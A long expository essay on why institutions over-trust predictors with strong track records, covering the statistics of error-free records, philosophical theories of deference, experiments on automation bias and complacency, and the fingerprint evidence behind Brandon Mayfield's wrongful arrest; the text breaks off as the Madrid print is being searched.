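# How institutions come to over-trust predictors with strong track records

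## What a track record can show, and how a probability comes to be treated as a certainty

Courts, hospitals, lenders and government agencies base many decisions on predictors. A predictor is any person, method or machine whose output an institution uses as a judgment about an unknown fact or a future event, such as a fingerprint examiner, a credit score, a bond rating, a program that reads X-rays or an AI system that answers questions. Institutions mostly choose a predictor for its track record, meaning how its past judgments compare with the truth in cases where the truth became known. A good record is a sound reason to rely on a predictor, but it can also lead people to treat a predictor that is usually right as if it were always right, and then they stop looking for its mistakes. Statisticians, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have each studied part of this problem, under names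 such as over-reliance, automation bias and epistemic deference ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief).

Suppose a predictor answers 200 questions and gives each answer a 95% probability of being right. If that figure is accurate, about ten of the answers will be wrong. If the errors are also independent, the number of wrong answers will usually fall between four and sixteen, and only about one batch in 28,500 will have none. An institution that treats every answer as settled has not planned for any errors. Nobody has the job of finding them, and the people they harm will have to persuade officials who regard the question as closed.

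### Calibration and ranking

The 95% is accurate if the predictor is calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 90% of the events to which it gives a 90% chance happen. A predictor can be calibrated without being able to rank cases by risk, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If one in ten of a lender's applicants would default, a model that gives every applicant a 10% chance of default is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. A model that gives 90% to every applicant who would default and 80% to every applicant who would repay ranks them perfectly, but a lender who believed its probabilities would turn everyone away.

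The usual measure of ranking, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Halving every score doesn't change the AUC. A high AUC is therefore a good reason to use a model to decide which cases to examine first, but it doesn't show whether 95% of the cases scored at 95% will have the outcome.

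### What a clean record proves

Many predictors attach no probability to their answers. An examiner reports a match or a program reports no tumour, and the institution has to work out the error rate from the record. The most persuasive record is one with no known errors, and people read too much into such records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) described fellow surgeons making this mistake during the boom in keyhole surgery, when they claimed zero mortality for their series of operations. The paper reminded them of a rule of thumb that after n cases without a failure, for n above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3/n.

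The 3 comes from finding the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, for small p, a value of p close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. A thousand clean cases are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. Supporting a claim of one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, and an office that could check ten answers against the truth every working day would need around twelve years to collect them.

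This bound is a worst case, so it makes a poor best guess. A much older formula, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, gives a best guess. After s successes in n cases, it estimates the probability that the next case succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If there have been no failures, the estimated probability that the next case fails is 1/(n + 2).

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate (3/n) | Laplace's estimate for the next case |
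|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.003% |

Laplace's formula assumes that, before any cases came in, every failure rate from zero to 100% was equally likely. That assumption is implausible for an experienced surgeon, and it affects the estimate. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, also aims to assume as little as possible, but it lowers the estimate after 1,000 clean cases from about one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such "noninformative" assumptions can give conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever people actually know, which might include how similar predictors have done. It also warns against carrying the 95% bound into later calculations as a precaution. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives one reason, which is that the pessimism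 compounds. If a process has two steps, each with 1,000 clean cases, adding their bounds gives 0.6%. But both failure rates would rarely be that high at once, and calculating the bound jointly on Laplace's assumption gives about 0.47%.

These refinements help a statistician choose between two operations, but they do little to show that a predictor is nearly perfect. Even 1,000 cases without an error barely distinguish a predictor that errs once in 2,000 from one that errs once in 100,000.

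### When a record carries over to the next case

All this arithmetic assumes that the next case resembles the old ones. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, gives the conditions for the 3/n rule as independent events with a constant probability. Institutions easily break these conditions. Suppose 180 of the 200 cases were easy, with two errors among them, and 20 were hard, with eight errors. The predictor was then right 95% of the time overall but 60% of the time on the hard cases. If half of the next 200 cases are hard, about 41 answers will be wrong, even though the predictor hasn't changed. Statisticians call such a change in the mix of cases distribution shift. Institutions can cause it themselves, because officials who have seen good results on routine work tend to send the predictor harder work.

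An error also enters the record only if someone discovers it, and many errors would not come to light in the ordinary course of events. An applicant whom a lender wrongly rejects never gets the chance to repay, and a wrongful conviction looks on file like any other conviction. If one error in five is discovered, then 1,000 cases with no known error put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of discovered errors and 1.5% on the rate of all errors. People who trust a predictor also check it less, so they discover fewer of its errors. Testing the predictor on cases where the tester already knows the truth avoids this problem. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), a paper on how experts present evidence to recipients such as juries, recommends that experts give the results of such tests along with their opinions, partly to discourage jurors from simply deferring to them.

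A track record supports a forecast only when it covers every case, or a sample chosen without regard to results. Suppose twenty surgeons each have a true death rate of 1% and each perform 100 operations. By luck alone, about seven of them will have no deaths. If only those seven publish, readers will see 700 operations without a death and calculate an upper bound of 0.43% for the death rate, less than half the true rate.

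Finally, the prediction must not affect the outcome. The usual example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment. The patient's death then counts as a success for the forecast.

### Deferring to a better judge

Even if the record is sound and the predictor really is better than the officials who use it, they must still decide how far to defer to it. One school of philosophers answers this question in terms of probabilities. Its basic principle, Reflection, has several versions, including those of Haim Gaifman (1988) and Adam Elga (2013). In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) write it as π(· | P = ρ) = ρ, where π stands for your own probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Conditional on the expert's probabilities being ρ, yours should be ρ too. For example, if the forecaster puts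 the chance of rain at 70%, you should too.

Reflection fails when experts doubt themselves. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure that hers is the opinion to follow. You are assuming that it is, so you give that claim 100% and can't match her on everything. Elga and others repaired the principle by having you adopt the probabilities the expert would hold if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired principle is too permissive. In their example, there are two possibilities, you give each 50%, and the expert is certain to give only 20% to whichever is true. You satisfy the repaired principle, but you would lose every bet you let this expert place for you.

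Their own proposal, Value, is that you defer to an expert when you would rather use her probabilities than yours for every decision. They compare this to granting someone power of attorney. They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates called Total Trust, E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t. This means that if you learn the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate is at least t as well.

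An institution can also defer to a predictor on some questions and not others. You might let a weather forecaster make every decision that depends on tomorrow's weather, but make your other decisions yourself. With this kind of limited deference, you can let a predictor decide without believing its stated probability. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure. You would still do at least as well by letting her choose as by choosing yourself, whatever the payoffs. An institution can therefore be right to let a predictor make a decision even when its stated probability is somewhat too high, but it should record the corrected probability.

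The other school starts from authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Zagzebski (2014) writes in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that the authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" rather than adding to them. The person still has the old reasons but does not weigh them against the authority. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry, but she does not weigh the hurry against the law. Zagzebski extends the view even to thermometers and GPS systems, according to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*.

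Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main support for this pre-emption view the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines a person who makes up her own mind first and then gives extra weight to the authority's verdict. Her error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight brings her round to its side, but stays at her own higher rate in the rest. She can match the authority's overall rate only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to guess the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

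Lackey has two objections to the view of authority behind this argument. First, the view would make the beliefs of irrational communities rational, since a person who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their teachings will serve her better than her own thinking. Second, it leaves people no way to reject an outrageous verdict, such as a trusted pastor's declaration that women are morally inferior to men, because the authority has replaced their evidence that the verdict is absurd.

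In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann answers the objection about outrageous verdicts by arguing that an expert displaces only the layperson's reasons that fall within the expert's own domain. The layperson keeps the rest, so a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may still take into account that every other doctor disagrees. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, lists further grounds that Grundmann allows, such as a logical mistake or a conflict with the findings of another discipline. Grundmann adds that a sense of absurdity is a poor guide anyway. For example, if a rope tied tightly round the equator were made twelve metres longer, it would stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which strikes most people as plainly false. Jäger points out that the objection about irrational communities works only if an authority is anyone whom people believe to be better informed.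 If an authority must actually be better informed, the supremacist's teacher is not one. Jäger concedes that this does not help people who have picked the wrong authority, and an institution that has never tested its predictor may be in that position.

Grundmann's reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes pre-emption much weaker than the slogan suggests. Raz's argument also carries a condition, that "there is no other relevant information available", and officials often have some, such as an alibi or a symptom that the form had no box for. In an earlier article, *To preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey concluded that people should not adopt a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own with them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar position for machines. By default he would defer to a system with an established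 advantage, but he lists four grounds for holding back: the question lies outside the domain where people have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. He thinks users will tend to overlook the last, because a strong statistical record leads them to assume that the machine has already taken their evidence into account.

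Neither school supports rounding a high probability up to certainty. Under Reflection, someone who defers to an expert's 95% also believes the claim at 95%. Granting the expert power of attorney means using the expert's probability in every decision, including whether to pay for a second look. At 95%, a reliable check is worth buying if it costs less than a twentieth of what the error would. Jäger restates pre-emption to cover degrees of belief, so that followers adopt the authority's belief whether it is full or partial, and if she is 95% sure, they should be too. The rats' policy of always choosing green is the best available, but it is wrong one time in four, so a gambler who followed it would still be making a mistake if he staked his house on each green flash.

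### The case for treating an answer as settled

Officials nevertheless have good reasons to act as though an answer were final. Most of their decisions are yes or no. A court cannot partly convict someone because it is 95% sure, and a surgeon must either operate or not. Checking an answer also costs money, and delay causes harm.

Second-guessing the predictor can also add errors. Suppose a reviewer who is right 80% of the time checks the 200 yes-or-no answers, and her errors are independent of the predictor's. She will disagree with it in about 46 cases, and the predictor will be right in 38 of them. If she overrules it in half of the 46, chosen at random, she corrects four errors and introduces nineteen, raising the total from ten to twenty-five. This example illustrates the Track Record Argument, which is hard to fault for routine decisions that are easy to reverse.

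But it only justifies a policy of acting on the predictor's answer, and gives no reason to ignore the 5%. Eight of the ten errors are among those 46 disagreements. A reviewer who should not overrule the predictor can still show a better-equipped reviewer which cases to examine, as long as her check was independent, meaning that she formed her judgment without knowing the predictor's answer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance on AI as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. It separates both from trust, which is an attitude, because someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. An official who accepts all 200 answers over-relies in all ten cases where the answer is wrong, but is still right 95% of the time. The reviewer who overrules at random over-relies in only six cases but under-relies in nineteen,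 and does much worse overall. A high rate of correct decisions is therefore no evidence of what the paper calls appropriate reliance, which means telling good advice from bad.

Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight against other available evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that a pilot who follows a faulty instruction with nothing to contradict it has made an error without showing bias. They distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence within their reach, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Making people look at the evidence ought to help with the weak form but may do nothing for the strong one. People may wrongly do what the machine recommends, or they may fail to act because no alarm sounded, as when a pilot using autopilot lets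 the aircraft drift off its altitude while the altimeter shows the drift. Some psychologists attribute the bias to saving effort, others to excessive trust.

Complacency is checking a predictor less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues consider the weak form of automation bias closely related, but complacency is a fault in how often people check, and it can persist for years before a case arises with evidence against the machine. It grows because checking a reliable predictor rarely turns up an error. At 95% accuracy, a checker goes through twenty answers on average to find one error, and at 99.9% she goes through a thousand. Laboratory studies of monitoring have measured the effects. People also err in the opposite direction. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an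 algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms them.

### How institutions drop the number

Ordinary procedure can remove the probability from a prediction before psychology plays any part, most simply through a threshold. A bank may reasonably lend to everyone whose estimated chance of default is under 5%, but it then labels applicants at 4.9% and 0.1% alike as "approved", and whoever buys the loans later may see only that label.

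Reporting a result as a category also makes a probability look like a certainty. The reader gets "match", "high risk" or a letter grade instead of a figure. Each label covers a range of probabilities, and that range can shift when the method changes, even if the label doesn't. A detective takes the match as a fact and builds on it, and so does the prosecutor. If a decision rests on three such answers, each 95% reliable and independent of the others, all three are right only 86% of the time.

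The law can then entrench an institution's trust in a machine. A legal presumption requires a court to accept something, such as that a machine was working properly, until a party produces evidence against it. This saves time when machines are reliable and disputes are rare, but it leaves the person harmed by an error to find it, and that person seldom has access to the machine's logs or the money for an expert. When challenges fail for lack of evidence, the machine's record stays clean, which then seems to justify the presumption.

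Liability gives decision-makers a reason to follow a predictor even when they doubt it. A doctor who follows the software and is wrong can point to the approved procedure, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she has to defend her own judgment. Suppose she would be blamed five times as much for a mistaken override as for following a mistaken answer. If she wants to minimize blame, she will override the software only when she thinks it is more than 83% likely to be wrong, so she will sign off on an answer that she thinks has a 50% chance of being wrong.

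## Experiments on people who supervise reliable machines

Most early experiments on complacency and automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. Pilots were handing more of their work to computers, and NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents already had a category for complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first to show in an experiment that complacency made people miss failures.

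### A steady machine and a changeable one

The volunteers worked at a computer screen, using a joystick to keep a target centred and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, a program monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the program caught one, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When the program missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the gauge corrected itself, so people who missed a fault got no sign that they had.

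*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment. Twenty-four adults each worked four sessions totalling two hours. In one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of that group, and nine for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block, so both groups had the same average number of missed faults to catch. Everyone was told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the program was not completely reliable and they had to deal with whatever it missed.

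People are usually quoted as catching about 82% of the program's failures when its reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. The 1992 report fits these figures. In it, the variable-reliability group was above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group stayed low. The gap was clear within about twenty minutes. The experimenters switched the program off for the last twenty minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up.

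The researchers had predicted this from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and similar encounters later strengthen that view. A program that did well in one block and badly in the next gave people no chance to settle into a fixed view. The researchers were surprised, however, that the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose program missed seven faults in every block were no more alert than people whose program missed two, although with only about six people in each subgroup, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Supervisors can apparently become complacent about a predictor that isn't very accurate, as long as it performs consistently.

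### Missed events and bad advice

Other experiments used machines that tell people what to do. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid to students who flew without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights containing 100 events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of the students, an aid announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

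Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call these errors of omission. Errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, were more common. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
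|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The published abstract leads with the finding that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the twelve events the aid got wrong. Over the whole task the aid helped. Students with it gave about eleven more correct responses on the other 88 events and about six fewer on those twelve. But this counts every event equally. If a mistake on one of the twelve did more than 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on one of the 88, the students would have been better off without the aid.

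The students underestimated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it doesn't explain these errors. They guessed, on average, that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still failed to look at gauges they knew were perfect. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Where attention goes

In their second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people only watch the gauges. These participants caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that complacency depends on what else people have to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention between a machine and everything else. A target drifts away as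 soon as the operator neglects the joystick, while the gauges seem to need no attention, so she mostly watches the target. She then misses a fault because no alarm prompted her to check the gauge, or follows a false alarm because it seemed to make checking unnecessary.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey found bias to be worse when an aid recommends a specific action rather than only helping with the analysis, and when users lack case-by-case information about the aid's confidence level.

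Later reviewers found automation bias in people with only one task, such as doctors reading heart traces with computer help, which seems to contradict the second experiment. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) explains that earlier research ties the bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks, and that the harder a machine's output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much. To check a computer's diagnosis, a doctor has to make their own, which takes more effort than glancing at a gauge to see whether the pointer is in the red.

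Expertise gives only limited protection against over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In a later study by Mosier's group, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Radiologists at every level of experience also do worse when software shows them a wrong suggestion. However, the reviews that Romeo and Conti summarize found that experience can reduce over-reliance, so it seems to lower the risk in some tasks without eliminating it.

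### Failing to look and overruling what one sees

A student who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. These two possibilities correspond to Jovchevski and colleagues' weak and strong forms of automation bias, and counting errors doesn't show which one occurred. Skitka ran studies in which nobody could overlook the contrary evidence. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. Skitka concluded that the errors in the flight task came from failing to check.

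In two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, people also showed no general preference for the computer. When only one source called for action, they tended to side with it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Some errors that look like obedience to a machine may therefore come from a reluctance to do nothing when warned of a problem.

These studies probably understate strong automation bias. People at work rarely see each source's reliability printed next to it, and the even average in the aircraft story hid one group of students who leaned towards the computer and another who leaned towards the gauges. Strong automation bias also occurs outside the laboratory. During the 2003 Iraq War, crews of the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators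 found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

Asking supervisors afterwards whether they checked may not reveal whether they did, because they can sincerely report seeing confirming evidence when there was none. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that, when describing their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

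### Accountability, training and a second pair of eyes

In the same study, Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people careful, or careful people may simply tend to feel responsible, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, the results give an institution little reason to expect much from a line in its procedures that makes the human responsible for the final decision.

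Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested the effects of working in pairs and of training. In the version that Skitka reported to NASA, 48 students did the flight task alone and 96 did it in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some received an explanation of automation bias and its two kinds of error. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. None of this changed the number of unannounced events that people missed. Only the explanation reduced errors of commission, to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This roughly agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, since people who received the explanation still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

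Pairs did no better than people working alone, which matters most to institutions that rely on a second signature. Crews missed about 31% of the unannounced events on average. Two independent checkers who each missed 31% would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second person may have failed to help partly because the experimenters gave the co-pilots multiplication problems as a stand-in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share a task.

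### How a better predictor can let more errors through

The number of errors that reach the outside world depends on both the predictor and the person checking it:

errors that get through = (predictor's error rate) × (share of those errors that the checker misses)

Suppose a predictor is wrong in 10% of cases and its checker misses 20% of the errors. Then 2.0% of all cases end in an uncorrected error. The institution buys a better predictor that is wrong in only 3% of cases, but the checker relaxes and now misses 80% of the errors, so the total rises to 2.4%. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that real institutions follow this pattern. The total rises only if the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here, it would have fallen if the checker had missed less than two-thirds of the errors. If the new predictor had been wrong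 in less than 2% of cases, the total would have fallen even if nobody had checked anything. By this measure, the danger therefore lies in moderate improvements rather than very large ones. The calculation also leaves out correct answers that the checker wrongly overturns, which become rarer if she intervenes less.

The results of the gauge experiment support both sides when the formula is applied to them. If people missed 67% of a steady program's failures, 8.4% of all faults went undetected with the better program (12.5% × 67%) and about 29% with the worse one (43.75% × 67%), so greater accuracy helped a great deal. But only about 5% went undetected with the changeable program, which missed 28% of faults on average, because people were watching it. A less accurate machine with an alert supervisor did better than a more accurate machine with a complacent one. The supervisor was complacent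 because the better machine was steady, though, and the experiment found no sign that higher accuracy by itself made people less alert. The evidence for that effect comes from the reviews that Romeo and Conti summarize, which found that higher accuracy can strengthen trust and make automation bias more likely.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

It makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency, because even an operator who divides her attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a gauge fails. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would check the gauge and then show that a real operator checks it less often.

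The criticism is serious, because a rational checker can let through more errors after the machine improves. Suppose a check costs $1 and always finds the error, and an uncorrected error costs $20. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, each check prevents an average loss of $2, so the checker should check everything, and 100 cases cost $100 with no uncorrected errors. If the machine is wrong 3% of the time, each check prevents an average loss of only 60 cents, so the checker should check nothing, and 100 cases cost an average of $60 with three uncorrected errors. More errors get through, but the total cost is lower, provided that the $20 covers all the harm an error does.

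*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the comparison that Moray asked for. It calculates the best strategy for sampling the displays in this kind of flight simulation and applies it to data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify looking less in this task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, which counts against efficiency as the explanation for their behavior. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should make it worse, so the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor performance.

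The 1992 experiment provides a better reply to Moray. The group with the changeable program caught far more failures than the group with the steady one and did no worse with the joystick or the fuel. Since both groups had the same instructions and faced the same average number of failures, the steady group could apparently have caught many more without doing worse on anything the experimenters measured. It may have saved mental effort, which they did not measure, but that saving seems unlikely to justify missing two-thirds of the failures it had been told to catch.

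Moray's standard also depends on whose losses are counted. In the example above, the checker stops checking because an error costs $20. If the error also costs an outsider $80, a check on the better machine saves $3 on average, so she should keep checking everything. A checker who counts only her employer's losses may be rational and still check far too little to protect the other people her decisions affect.

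### Outside the laboratory

Nobody could die in these simulations, and most of Skitka's volunteers were students earning course credit, so people might be more careful when the stakes are higher. The studies of pilots partly address the concern about students, but they too took place in simulators. On the other hand, the sessions lasted a couple of hours at most and the machines failed often. Even the better program in the gauge experiment missed a fault every five minutes. A hospital or a court may use a predictor for months before anyone notices an error, which gives habits much longer to form.

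The volunteers also worked outside any institution. Nobody set them a quota, blamed them for overriding the computer or built a case on their answers. An employer can make checking impossible by allowing no time for it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that Israeli military analysts in the Gaza war sometimes spent only a few seconds approving each target that an AI system had generated. They class errors made under that kind of pressure as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, because the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets.

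The students in Skitka's experiment also had gauges that they knew were always right, so they could check the aid by looking across the screen. But institutions often have to check a predictor against uncertain evidence, or against the opinion of someone who has already seen the predictor's answer.

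## Fingerprint identification and the wrongful arrest of Brandon Mayfield

Fingerprint laboratories have usually checked an examiner's answer by having a second examiner review it, already knowing what the first one decided. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its laboratory had matched his fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed on the match, and all four were wrong. The Spanish police found the man who had left the print, so investigators could check the examiners' reasoning point by point against the correct answer, which is rarely possible.

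### How examiners compare prints

A touch can leave an outline of the fingertip's raised ridges in sweat or grease, which police call a latent print. It is often smudged, and on average it covers only about a fifth of the area that police record when they roll an inked finger across a card. Examiners look for three levels of detail. The broadest is the overall pattern, such as a loop or a whorl, which many people share. Next are the "points" where a ridge ends or splits in two. The finest are pores and the shapes of ridge edges, which show up only in a very clear print.

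FBI examiners follow a procedure called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner first studies the latent print by itself, compares it with the known print feature by feature, and decides whether they agree closely enough to have come from the same finger. A single difference that the examiner cannot attribute to a smear or some other cause of distortion rules out a match. A second examiner then verifies any match.

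The FBI stopped requiring a minimum number of matching points in the late 1940s, so the decision to declare a match depends on the examiner's judgment. Stephen Meagher of the FBI and David Ashbaugh of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, two leading defenders of the method, testified at a 1999 hearing that this step is subjective. Even so, the profession's standards did not allow "possible" or "probable" identifications. Witnesses at the hearing described only three answers, "absolutely him, absolutely not him, and absolutely I don't know." An examiner who was 95% sure had to either claim certainty or say "I don't know."

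### How long use came to count as proof

An Illinois court accepted fingerprint evidence in 1911, and in 1936 a federal appeals court called it "about the surest method known". In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that federal judges must check whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. Judges may ask whether the method has been tested, how often it errs, whether it has published standards, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether other experts accept it.

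In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), Judge David Hamilton heard one witness, Meagher, and decided that fingerprint identification easily met the standard for expert evidence. Hamilton wrote that a century of trials, with liberty and sometimes life at stake, had tested the method, and that this "track record" gave far more assurance than a single peer-reviewed article would. He called the government's claim of a zero error rate "breathtaking" and accepted that individual examiners could make mistakes. Nobody had given him any figures, but he still concluded that the error rate was "vanishingly small" when the defence had a fair chance to challenge the evidence. The defence had offered no evidence of errors, and he counted that in the method's favour.

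Hamilton argued partly from the fact that in a hundred years nobody had found two fingers with identical prints. This supports the claim that every fingerprint is unique, but an examiner has to work from a smudged fragment, and fragments from two different fingers may look alike. A study that the government used in other cases had a similar weakness. It compared 50,000 prints with one another and put the chance of two people having identical partial prints at one in 10^27. Its partial prints were clean prints cropped to a smaller size, with none of the smearing found at a crime scene.

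Meagher testified that the method itself had an error rate of zero if examiners followed it, and that any mistakes were the practitioner's. David Stoney, a forensic scientist who testified for the defence, rightly replied that there can be no fingerprint examination without an examiner. Meagher's definition would make almost any method perfect, since its defenders could blame every wrong answer on the person who applied it.

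Judge Louis Pollak (2002), in *United States of America v. Carlos Ivan Llera Plaza*, agreed with Stoney. In January 2002 he ruled that a century of trials "cannot substitute for scientific testing". Under his ruling, examiners could show the jury how two prints resembled each other, but they could not say that the prints matched. His opinion also describes a survey in which Meagher sent a defendant's prints to state agencies across the country. Nine did not make the identification the FBI had made. Meagher sent them enlargements with the matching features marked and asked them to reconsider, and all nine changed their answers.

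The government asked Pollak to reconsider, and in March he reversed himself in *United States v. Llera Plaza*. The FBI had shown him the results of 447 proficiency tests that its examiners took between 1995 and 2001, with only four errors. One was a false match, which Meagher attributed to a clerical slip. Allan Bayle, a former Scotland Yard examiner, testified that if he gave his experts these tests, "they'd fall about laughing." Pollak agreed that the tests were too easy. Even if they had been realistic, they could have proved little. The 431 tests that the FBI set internally produced no false matches, but by the 3/n rule that is consistent with a false match in up to 0.7% of tests.

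In March, Pollak still did not accept that trials were scientific tests, but he changed his mind, partly because Britain had abandoned its own minimum of sixteen points and partly because courts let many other experts give subjective opinions. He also noted that nobody had shown him a wrong identification by an FBI examiner, and concluded that there was "no evidence" of an unacceptably high error rate, so the lack of data, which had counted against the government in January, now counted against the defence.

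### Why trials do not score a method

To measure examiners' accuracy from trials, someone would have to establish independently of the fingerprint who touched the object. The verdict often depends on the print, so a conviction doesn't confirm the match. An acquittal doesn't show that the examiner was wrong either, because the defendant may have touched the object innocently. Examiners may also never hear the verdict. Pollak asked Meagher whether any defendant had been acquitted in the sixty or more trials in which he had testified to a match. Meagher couldn't say, because he often had no occasion to learn the outcome.

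Hamilton's best argument was that the defence can hire its own examiner to look at the same two images. Havvard had a consulting expert but never called a witness to dispute the match. An adversarial trial gives the defence a motive to look for mistakes, a check that most predictors don't face. But it helps only if the defence's expert can see the mistake, which Mayfield's expert couldn't.

### The print from Madrid

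On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a blue plastic bag connected with the attack. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven points on it and searched a database holding the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The search returned Mayfield as one of the candidates, because the FBI had his prints from his military service and from an arrest when he was a teenager.

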